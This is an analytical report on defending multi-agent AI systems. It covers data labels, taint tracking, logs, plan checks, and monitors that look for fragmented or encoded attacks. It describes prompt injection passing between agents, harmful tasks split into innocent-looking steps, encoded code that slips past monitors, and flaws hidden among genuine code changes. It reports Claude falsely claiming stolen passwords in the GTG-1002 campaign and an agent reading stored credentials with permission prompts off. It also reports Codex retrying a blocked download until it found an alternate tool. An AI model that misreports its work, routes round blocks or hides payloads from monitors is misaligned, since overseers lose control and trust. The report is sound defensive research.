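Kolluri and colleagues think these comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent send money or delete files without a person's approval, and the benchmarks ignore the time this takes. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, even a basic system of labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only when it couldn't show that an action was allowed. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when it plans, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

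The kind of approval matters too. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, a person can either approve each action or confirm once that the email is genuine. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent request the single confirmation for untrusted data, but not for confidential data. They argue that a person should approve each release of private information because whether it is allowed depends too much on the situation. The same rule should apply to the survey page.

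### Where tracking fails

Labels can disappear when data pass from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another email a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. CaMeL protected all three agents, and the orchestrator and the database agent handled the text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the email agent, which treats the orchestrator's messages as orders. The email agent followed the planted instruction and also sent the details to an outside address.

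Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that nearly any hierarchy of agents that reads untrusted data has this weakness, even if each agent is secure on its own. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the record of sources attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and never with the separate channels. In the test of professional work, the channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. But the researchers set no rules about who may read what, so the absence of successful injections doesn't show whether the system would keep personnel data off a web page.

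Paraphrase is harder to handle because a model's summary of a confidential file may share no phrase with the original, and nobody can look inside the model to see which inputs it used. To be safe, FIDES gives the model's output the labels of everything in its context, so rewording can't remove a label. But labels accumulate. An agent that read the staff list early in the morning would produce restricted documents all morning, even when they had nothing to do with staff. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

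The alternative is to work out which inputs actually mattered. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, do this with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph of where each piece of outside content went, and it saves the graph between sessions. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it looks for the content in what the agent sent:

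1. It checks for a unique marker that it attached when the agent first read the content.
2. It looks for shared stretches of text.
3. It compares meanings, first with the whole source and then with short pieces of it.
4. If it finds nothing, a language model judges whether the agent would still have taken the action if the content had been neutral.

The last stage covers implicit influence, such as when a web page leads an agent to use a different tool but none of the page's words appear in the result.

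Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 of their own scenarios. In half of them, outside content reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of those 200 and 16 of the other 200, for a true positive rate of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 8%. FIDES flagged 108 and 106 respectively, which is hardly better than chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FIDES, which is designed to restrict every path that data might take, not to decide afterwards whether a particular text took one. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks tested, which may reflect how it was connected to them more than its method.

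Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that had been repeatedly paraphrased or stored for a long time. Its false alarms were mostly outputs that covered the same subject as the source but weren't derived from it. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it doesn't keep any tasks from being completed, but it also can't stop a page from going online.

One scenario closely resembles a task split across sessions. On the first day, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in its memory. On the fourth day, in a new session, someone asks for an operations report, and the agent finds the note and includes the figures. FIDES covered only the second session, in which an agent read its own notes and wrote a report. NeuroTaint had stored the label with the note and could connect the two sessions.

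That works only for stores the tracker covers. If the first survey agent saved the answers in a tracked folder and an employee then pasted them into a personal spreadsheet, the label would be lost. Several newer designs extend this coverage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeFlow, which passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages and tool events. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted readers before work begins. A separate model then compares the records an agent has accessed with the text the agent is about to send, so it can detect a paraphrase that a filter on outgoing text alone would miss.

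### Recorded actions

Records of tool activity add to data labels by showing what agents did with the data. It is harder for a requester to disguise a task in these records than in a prompt, because the requester doesn't write them. For example, someone filing a ticket can call an export of the staff list a "seating plan", but the database log still shows which table and columns the agent read, how many rows, and under which account.

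An agent's report of its own work can be less reliable than a record of its tool activity. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A record of the login attempts would have shown the failures.

Single entries in such a log usually reveal little, so a monitor should look at sequences and destinations. It is normal for an agent to read the staff list and then save a seating plan, but an agent that reads the staff list and the survey answers and then writes to a page every employee can open should be questioned. In most companies, destinations that matter would include an outside address that no agent has used before, a personal storage account and a public code repository. Quantity also matters, because an agent can use the same tool to look up one colleague or export all 400.

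Still, the log records actions but not their purpose, so the harmful survey and its harmless twin leave identical entries. A sequence of actions can also look alarming when its purpose is innocent, as the security company Sophos found when it examined coding agents on its customers' computers.

### Honest agents that set off alarms

Sophos sells software that watches Windows computers for behaviour typical of attackers. Some of the software's rules block an action, and others silently record it for later analysis. For *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), Sophos counted the computers on which AI agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor set off a rule during seven days in June 2026. It sorted the results by the categories of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

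Of the hits on blocking rules, 56.2% were for access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% were for running suspicious commands or programs. Another 4.1% came from a stricter protection mode. In every one of those cases that Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a program that few other computers had, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Of the hits on silent rules, 38.5% were for behaviour associated with avoiding detection, and 34.0% were for network traffic like that between attackers and the machines they control. Sophos attributes these hits to the agents' network calls, the extra processes they start and the way they write commands.

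| What the agent did | Why it set off a rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Code used a browser add-on, GStack, that decrypted login data saved in the browser | Password-stealing programs do the same |
| Claude closed the browser and ran a script that read its stored credentials | Also typical of password theft |
| Agents wrote commands with an unusual way of formatting text | Attackers used it to disguise commands when Sophos wrote the rule, more than five years ago |
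| Codex tried to download the Python programming language with tools built into Windows | Attackers often use the same tools to fetch their own programs |
| Cursor put a script in the folder of programs that start with Windows | Attackers do this to survive a restart |

The rule for decrypting browser data was the most common credential alarm, with 42.6% of the hits in that category. One of the rules for Python scripts accounted for another 36.2%. Sophos considers the GStack case almost certainly harmless, because the agent was only automating a browser. It is more concerned about the second case, in which Claude also listed the passwords stored in Windows and was running with its permission prompts switched off. Sophos says that alone would be enough for one of its analysts to call the customer.

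The Codex case shows how an agent doing legitimate work can look like a human attacker. The file came from Python's official website. When Sophos blocked the first tool, Codex tried variations of the same command for ten minutes. Three seconds after the last attempt, it switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. Security analysts used to treat such persistence as a sign of a human attacker, since a simple malicious script would have stopped at the first failure. Coding agents now routinely persist like this, because trying another way is part of what makes them useful.

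These percentages are not a false positive rate. Sophos doesn't say how many computers ran agents, so the alarms could have come from one in ten of them or one in 10,000. It also doesn't say how many alarms there were. The percentages for the blocking rules are consistent with a total as small as 73, though the true number may be much larger. A single week of data can't show a trend, although Sophos calls the trend clear while describing the data as a first, short look. Sophos also couldn't settle every case. For example, it never saw the contents of the script that Cursor tried to install.

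The study shows convincingly that unusual activity alone doesn't separate attackers from honest agents. A command that decrypts saved passwords is strong evidence of theft in a company with no coding agents, but much weaker evidence once many employees use an add-on that runs it every day. Because honest agents then far outnumber attackers, most alarms of this kind will be false.

Sophos has adjusted the old rule about text formatting and expects to adjust others for agents it recognises, rather than switch the rules off. But it would keep blocking some actions whoever is behind them, because an agent that decrypts every saved password creates a risk even if its user only wanted to test a website. Sophos needs to decide whether any agent should have the authority to take those actions on an employee's computer, but it doesn't need to work out whether it is dealing with an attacker.

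For other alarms, the destination and class of the data are more useful than how odd the command looks. Codex used a suspicious method to fetch a public file from its official source, and no confidential data left the machine. A check on destination and data class would have allowed the download.

By contrast, the survey tickets would set off none of the rules in the Sophos study, because two exports, a join and a new web page are routine work for office agents. To catch them, a monitor would need information about what the respondents were promised and what the page was about to show.

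## Judging the assembled plan or product

The harm in the staff survey comes from combining three ordinary pieces of work, so a company could let the pieces through and check the whole. It could check the plan after an orchestrator has divided the task but before any agent starts a step, or check the product once the steps have formed a program, file, page or message but before anyone runs, releases or sends it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, writes the question for a plan as whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that plan π satisfies safety rule φ.

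| | Plan check | Product check |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to see | Every step, what passes between the steps, and where the result will go | The finished product in readable form, and where it is about to go |
| In the staff survey | The three tickets as one job, with the survey invitation | The web page, with the survey invitation |
| What agents have already done | Nothing | Exported both tables and joined them |

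Checking the plan protects the respondents better, because after the join anyone who can open the shared folder can read the named answers. But this check requires a written plan, and the page can be produced without one. If the facilities analyst asks an orchestrator for a page showing who said what, the orchestrator writes out the three steps and the company can read them together. If the analyst files the tickets by hand, the plan exists only in the analyst's head, and if three people file one ticket each, there may never have been a plan.

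Some systems check actions against a plan that covers too little of the work. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent begins, and software then tests every tool call against that policy. If the company treated each survey ticket as a separate task, it would get three policies, and each would probably allow its own step. The check therefore has to cover the whole job that the tickets came from.

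### Fourteen business requests

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested plan checks on 14 routine-sounding requests in finance, information security and personnel work. The language model gpt-oss-20b wrote the requests and, as the orchestrator, split each into three steps. One request was for live customer figures that board members could read on their own devices. The plan was to extract the customer records, reformat them and publish them through an outside dashboard service. Finance departments do all of these things, but the scenario's policy required approval before customer data went to such a service.

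A second language model, Mistral 7B, read each complete plan with the written policies and judged whether the steps together broke a particular clause. Four fixed information-flow rules also flagged risky combinations, such as a very broad data request in one step and an outside destination in another. Mistral 7B flagged ten of the 14 plans as breaking policy. The flow rules flagged nine of those ten, and neither method flagged any of eight innocent plans.

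Six kinds of classifier were almost useless for separating these harmful plans from innocent ones. Four flagged none of the 42 steps in the harmful plans. A fifth, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42, but also seven of 24 innocent steps. The sixth, a prompt-injection detector that read whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 harmful plans and all eight innocent ones. These results are more mixed than the published abstract suggests, since it reports that every step passed all six.

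### "Necessary and sufficient"

Ahad and colleagues conclude that checking the plan before any step runs is "both necessary and sufficient" to close the gap. Their evidence for "sufficient" is partly circular. A plan counted as a successful attack only if the judge called it unsafe, so the judge could not have missed one. All 14 plans scored as harmful on a separate rubric. If those scores are right, the judge caught ten of the 14, and the judge and the flow rules together caught 13. But the rubric may well have been too strict, because it also flagged five of 14 versions that the researchers had designed to comply with policy.

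The false positive rate of zero was measured on eight innocent plans. If the true rate were 31% and the errors were independent, eight such plans would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time. The researchers also wrote the innocent requests themselves and kept them clearly within the rules, for example by asking only for totals or using internal channels. Innocent requests in real work are often less clearly within the rules.

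Of the four plans left out of the headline count, the one most like the staff survey joined personnel fields that could together identify people, without the required approval from the data protection officer. The judge answered "uncertain", so the plan did not count as a successful attack, although a flow rule for combined data flagged it. A company that relied on the judge alone would have allowed this plan unless it sent uncertain cases to a person.

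There is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that judging the assembled plan is necessary. Ahad and colleagues define a plan's fragmentation score as 1 minus the highest suspicion score that any classifier gives any step. They prove that a plan passes every per-step check with threshold τ exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − τ. This follows directly from the definition of a threshold, so it can't rule out a better classifier that gives the same steps higher scores. Ruling that out would take evidence that the steps match ordinary work, as in Hu and Wang's bound.

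Some of the paper's results suggest that a better per-step check might work. In 12 of the 14 plans, at least one step scored 4 out of 5 when judged separately with the rubric, the same score that marked a whole plan as harmful. Without matching scores for innocent steps, we can't tell how many false alarms this check would raise. Label tracking like that used in FIDES might also stop some of these plans at the last step, because the customer records would still carry their label when an agent tried to send them out.

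Ahad and colleagues also warn that better orchestrators make the problem worse. With Llama 3.1 8B as the orchestrator, only five of the 14 requests led to a plan that broke policy, compared with ten for gpt-oss-20b. But Llama produced a usable plan for only nine requests, and the difference between five out of nine and ten out of 14 could easily be chance.

The study gives a company good reason to try a plan check, because it takes one extra model call per plan and found problems that most of the classifiers missed. Ahad and colleagues recommend automatic blocking only when the judge's confidence is very high, as it was for four of the ten plans. The other six would have gone to a human reviewer.

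### Proving that a plan follows the rules

A company can also check a plan by mathematical proof. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns written policies into logical formulas and has the agent write its plan in a small programming language. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the formulas. If the proof fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

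For the survey company, one such formula might be:

∀*p*: Publish. ∃*a*: Approve. *a* ≺ *p* ∧ page(*a*) = page(*p*) ∧ result(*a*) = yes

The formula requires that every publication *p* come after an approval *a* of the same page. The survey plan has no approval step, so the proof would fail before anyone exported a table. A formula can also require a later step, such as deleting the joined table once the page is online. A plan check can determine whether the plan includes that deletion, while a monitor that approves one action at a time can't determine whether it will happen.

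He and colleagues measured how much the proofs helped on 50 tasks for an airline's customer service agent.

| What the system included | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, unchecked | 13 | 27 |
| A plan, checked by proof | 10 | 24 |
| Checked plans built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a monitor on every tool call | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan removed only three violations for each model. Some plans never passed every proof, and agents sometimes departed from plans that had. This is direct evidence that a plan check is not sufficient, at least when nothing makes the agents follow the plan. The zeros in the bottom row are weaker evidence for the monitor than they appear, because the monitor blocks breaches of the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. If a formula were missing or wrong, both the monitor and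 the count would miss the breach. The researchers did correct some wrong formulas and add missing ones while auditing their results.

The plans were still useful to the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative, because a blocked agent could look up another permitted route. The average cost per task rose from about 34 to 80 cents, and writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks. But these were ordinary tasks with known rules, and none was a split attack.

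### Reading the finished program

A product check examines what the agents made, so it isn't affected if they depart from the plan. It works only if the monitor can read the product. Hu and Wang tested this with their data-stealing program, which agents had passed to each other in fragments inside ordinary-looking reports.

They first joined the reports and gave the combined text to a monitor trained only on innocent examples. The monitor responded mainly to text that resembled computer code. Its AUROC averaged 0.874 across four ways of wrapping the fragments, meaning that it ranked the attack as more suspicious in about seven of every eight pairs of an attack and an innocent example. That is a good result for a monitor trained without attack examples, but a simple check for code at each step did even better on the same fragments.

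A monitor that ranks runs well may still catch few attacks. When Hu and Wang let the monitor flag 5% of innocent runs, it flagged only 25% of the attacks. At those rates, a company that makes 1,000 products a month, four of them harmful, would catch one harmful product and get about 50 false alarms.

They then ran 50 attacks that used an encoding to hide the code inside ordinary sentences. All the monitors below could flag about 5% of innocent runs.

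| What the monitor worked from | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| All the fragments, still encoded | 0 of 50 |
| The fragments after a set of common decoders | 0 of 50 |
| A language model's guesses at the hidden program | 6 of 50 |
| All the fragments, read by a trained injection detector | 10 of 50 |
| The decoded program | 50 of 50 |

Seeing every fragment didn't help when the content was unreadable. The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the harmless runs and could rarely reconstruct the program. The monitor that blocked every attack was given the family of encodings in advance, so Hu and Wang treat its result as an upper limit on what a monitor could achieve and don't propose it as a defence a company could install.

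A company may be able to get round this problem by inspecting each program just before it runs. A computer can't run an encoded program until something decodes it, so a company that controls the tool its agents use to run code can inspect the decoded program there without having to guess the encoding. This follows from how programs run, but Hu and Wang didn't test it. The check covers only what the program contains at the start, so the company should also limit which files and outside addresses a running program can reach.

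### When innocent work is also code

Most of Hu and Wang's innocent examples were reports containing no code, which made the attacks' code easy to spot, but agents at a software company write code routinely. When the researchers compared their attacks with innocent code that used the same libraries, the AUROC of the assembled-text monitor fell to 0.090. The monitor ranked the innocent code as more suspicious in about 91% of pairs, because real code looks more like code than an attack scattered through several reports does. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to flag 96% of the innocent code.

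Reversing the scores would fix this test, but the monitor would then flag text for looking too little like code. It would be wrong most of the time on the original reports, and most companies produce both kinds of text.

The monitor that read the decoded program still separated the two groups perfectly, but it would need a higher alarm threshold for code. Innocent reports never scored above 0.120, while innocent code averaged 0.897 and the attack scored 1.240. A threshold of 0.2 would have worked perfectly in an office that produced only reports, but it would have stopped a typical piece of innocent code.

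Looking for code also fails when the harmful product isn't a program. Hu and Wang tested one harmful instruction written in ordinary language and got an AUROC of 0.406, compared with 0.956 for the code attack. One example can't establish a general rate, but it's clear enough that the method failed here because the instruction contained no code to find, which is also true of the survey page.

### One flaw among many innocent changes

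Code reviewers normally read the program in plain form, but the harmful part may be a few lines among thousands. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) reports a survey in which 37.7% of human reviewers said they had difficulty judging the overall effect of a change to several files. Two recent studies measured how well AI reviewers perform.

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) built 208 attacks on ten open-source projects and showed them to AI code reviewers in several forms. Splitting an attack over several pull requests left the detection rate unchanged or raised it by up to five points in each of six combinations of reviewer and model, probably because each extra pull request gave the reviewer another chance to notice something. Many of the pieces evidently looked suspicious on their own.

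Adding innocent changes had a much larger effect. The researchers mixed the attacks with up to 24 genuine pull requests and compared two ways of reviewing them. The ranges cover three review systems, all using Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | One pull request at a time | Everything together |
|---|---|---|
| No innocent pull requests | 60–71% detected | 56–67% detected |
| 24 innocent pull requests | 50–60% detected | 16–22% detected |

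A reviewer that saw all the changes at once did far worse than one that worked through them in order. The first reviewer had to find the few changes that affected one another in a window full of unrelated work. That differs from judging an assembled product, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the case for judging the whole.

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect with stronger reviewers that could run and repair the code. Attacking agents hid 1,088 working security flaws in 14 widely used libraries, and a hidden test showed whether each flaw survived review. Three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the flaws. They missed almost none of the simplest attacks, which were contained in a single change, but missed 17% to 24% of those hidden among 50 to 199 genuine changes.

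The researchers then gave one of the reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5, the same 143 attacks in two forms. It caught 80% when it saw the full history and 90% when it saw only the changes the attacker had edited and the changes that depended on those. A product check should aim for the shorter version, but the researchers already knew which changes to include. A company would have to identify them from provenance records or from connections in the code.

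Sonnet 5 looked at none of the harmful lines in 38% of the attacks it missed in the longer histories. Making reviewers read every changed line might therefore help, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this. The reviewers ran the project's own tests more often in reviews where they missed the flaw, so passing those tests was little reassurance. Writing a new test for the changed code was more strongly associated with catching the flaw.

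What a company does after a rejection also affects these rates. GPT-6-Sol missed 100 attacks, but in 79 of them it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code. If the company had discarded every change that GPT-6-Sol rejected, at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks would have got through, or about 2%. Whether that would be a good policy depends on how many harmless changes the reviewer would also reject, and neither study gives a false positive rate for its reviewers.

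A reviewer can also see everything it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, two changes to a login feature together let a stolen login keep working for too long. The reviewer described both changes correctly but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, so it did not flag them. A written rule about how long logins may last would have helped more than a better view of the code.

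### Assembly on someone else's computer

These checks all fail if someone assembles the parts outside the company's systems. The analyst could request the two exports, copy both files to a laptop and join them in a spreadsheet, and the company would never hold a plan or a finished page. Hu and Wang exclude assembly across sessions from their main claims. Ahad and colleagues ran their plans in a simulated system where the defender could see every step, so their detection rates don't apply here.

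The exports are then the last products the company controls, and it has to judge them with their possible uses in mind. One option is a trial join. Before releasing the staff list, the database tool could join it internally to whatever the same analyst has already exported and count how many respondents the result would identify. If the count was high, the tool could hold the staff list until somebody had read the survey invitation.

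A trial join needs a record of what each person has taken, and it covers only tables that the company holds, so it would miss a colleague's start year copied from a public career profile. It would also work poorly on material less regular than tables, such as code or technical advice. Pieces of these can fit together in thousands of ways, compared with only a few for two tables, and a model provider would have to guess which combination the user had in mind.

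The company could instead keep both tables on its own systems and let analysts export only results, such as average scores for groups of at least five people. That would leave very little to assemble elsewhere. Honest analysts could no longer work with the data in their own tools, so this restriction is easier to justify for anonymous complaints than for a seating plan.

### Harm that comes from use

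Some products are harmless when the agents finish them but become harmful later. Suppose the company publishes the named page from the harmless twin, and a year later a new manager uses it to find and dismiss the people who complained most. The plan broke no rule, and the respondents had consented to the page. Nobody checking the product could have predicted this, and refusing every page that somebody might misuse would mean refusing almost every page.

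Software has the same problem. The same code may be used to test one's own server with heavy traffic or to overload someone else's. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting on software security found it very hard to determine intent from a single change to a program. They suggested that reviewers might also need to consider the contributor's history and the later effects of the change.

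The control often works better at the moment of use. The traffic tool could run only after its user has proved control of the server. The survey page could be open only to the people planning the offices, and be taken down when the project ends. The company can set such conditions in a product check when it releases the page, even though it can't know what a future reader will do. The conditions work only while the company controls access, because anyone with a saved copy of the page can still read it after the project ends.

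### The same page in both cases

A judge that reads only the plan or the page can't distinguish the original survey from its harmless counterpart. Ahad and colleagues didn't test this case, because their innocent requests asked for less data or used safer channels, which a judge could see in the plan.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a more suitable test. Each task has a harmless and a risky version, with the same request and available actions. The versions differ in one official fact, such as whether somebody has given approval. An agent chooses a course of action once, and the researchers carry it out in both versions. They record whether it breaks policy in the risky version and whether it completes the task in the harmless one.

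In the survey pair, an agent that publishes immediately succeeds with the harmless page but breaks the promise with the other. An agent that does nothing protects everyone but never delivers the page that the second group of respondents agreed to. An agent that first checks what the respondents agreed to can publish the harmless page and stop the other.
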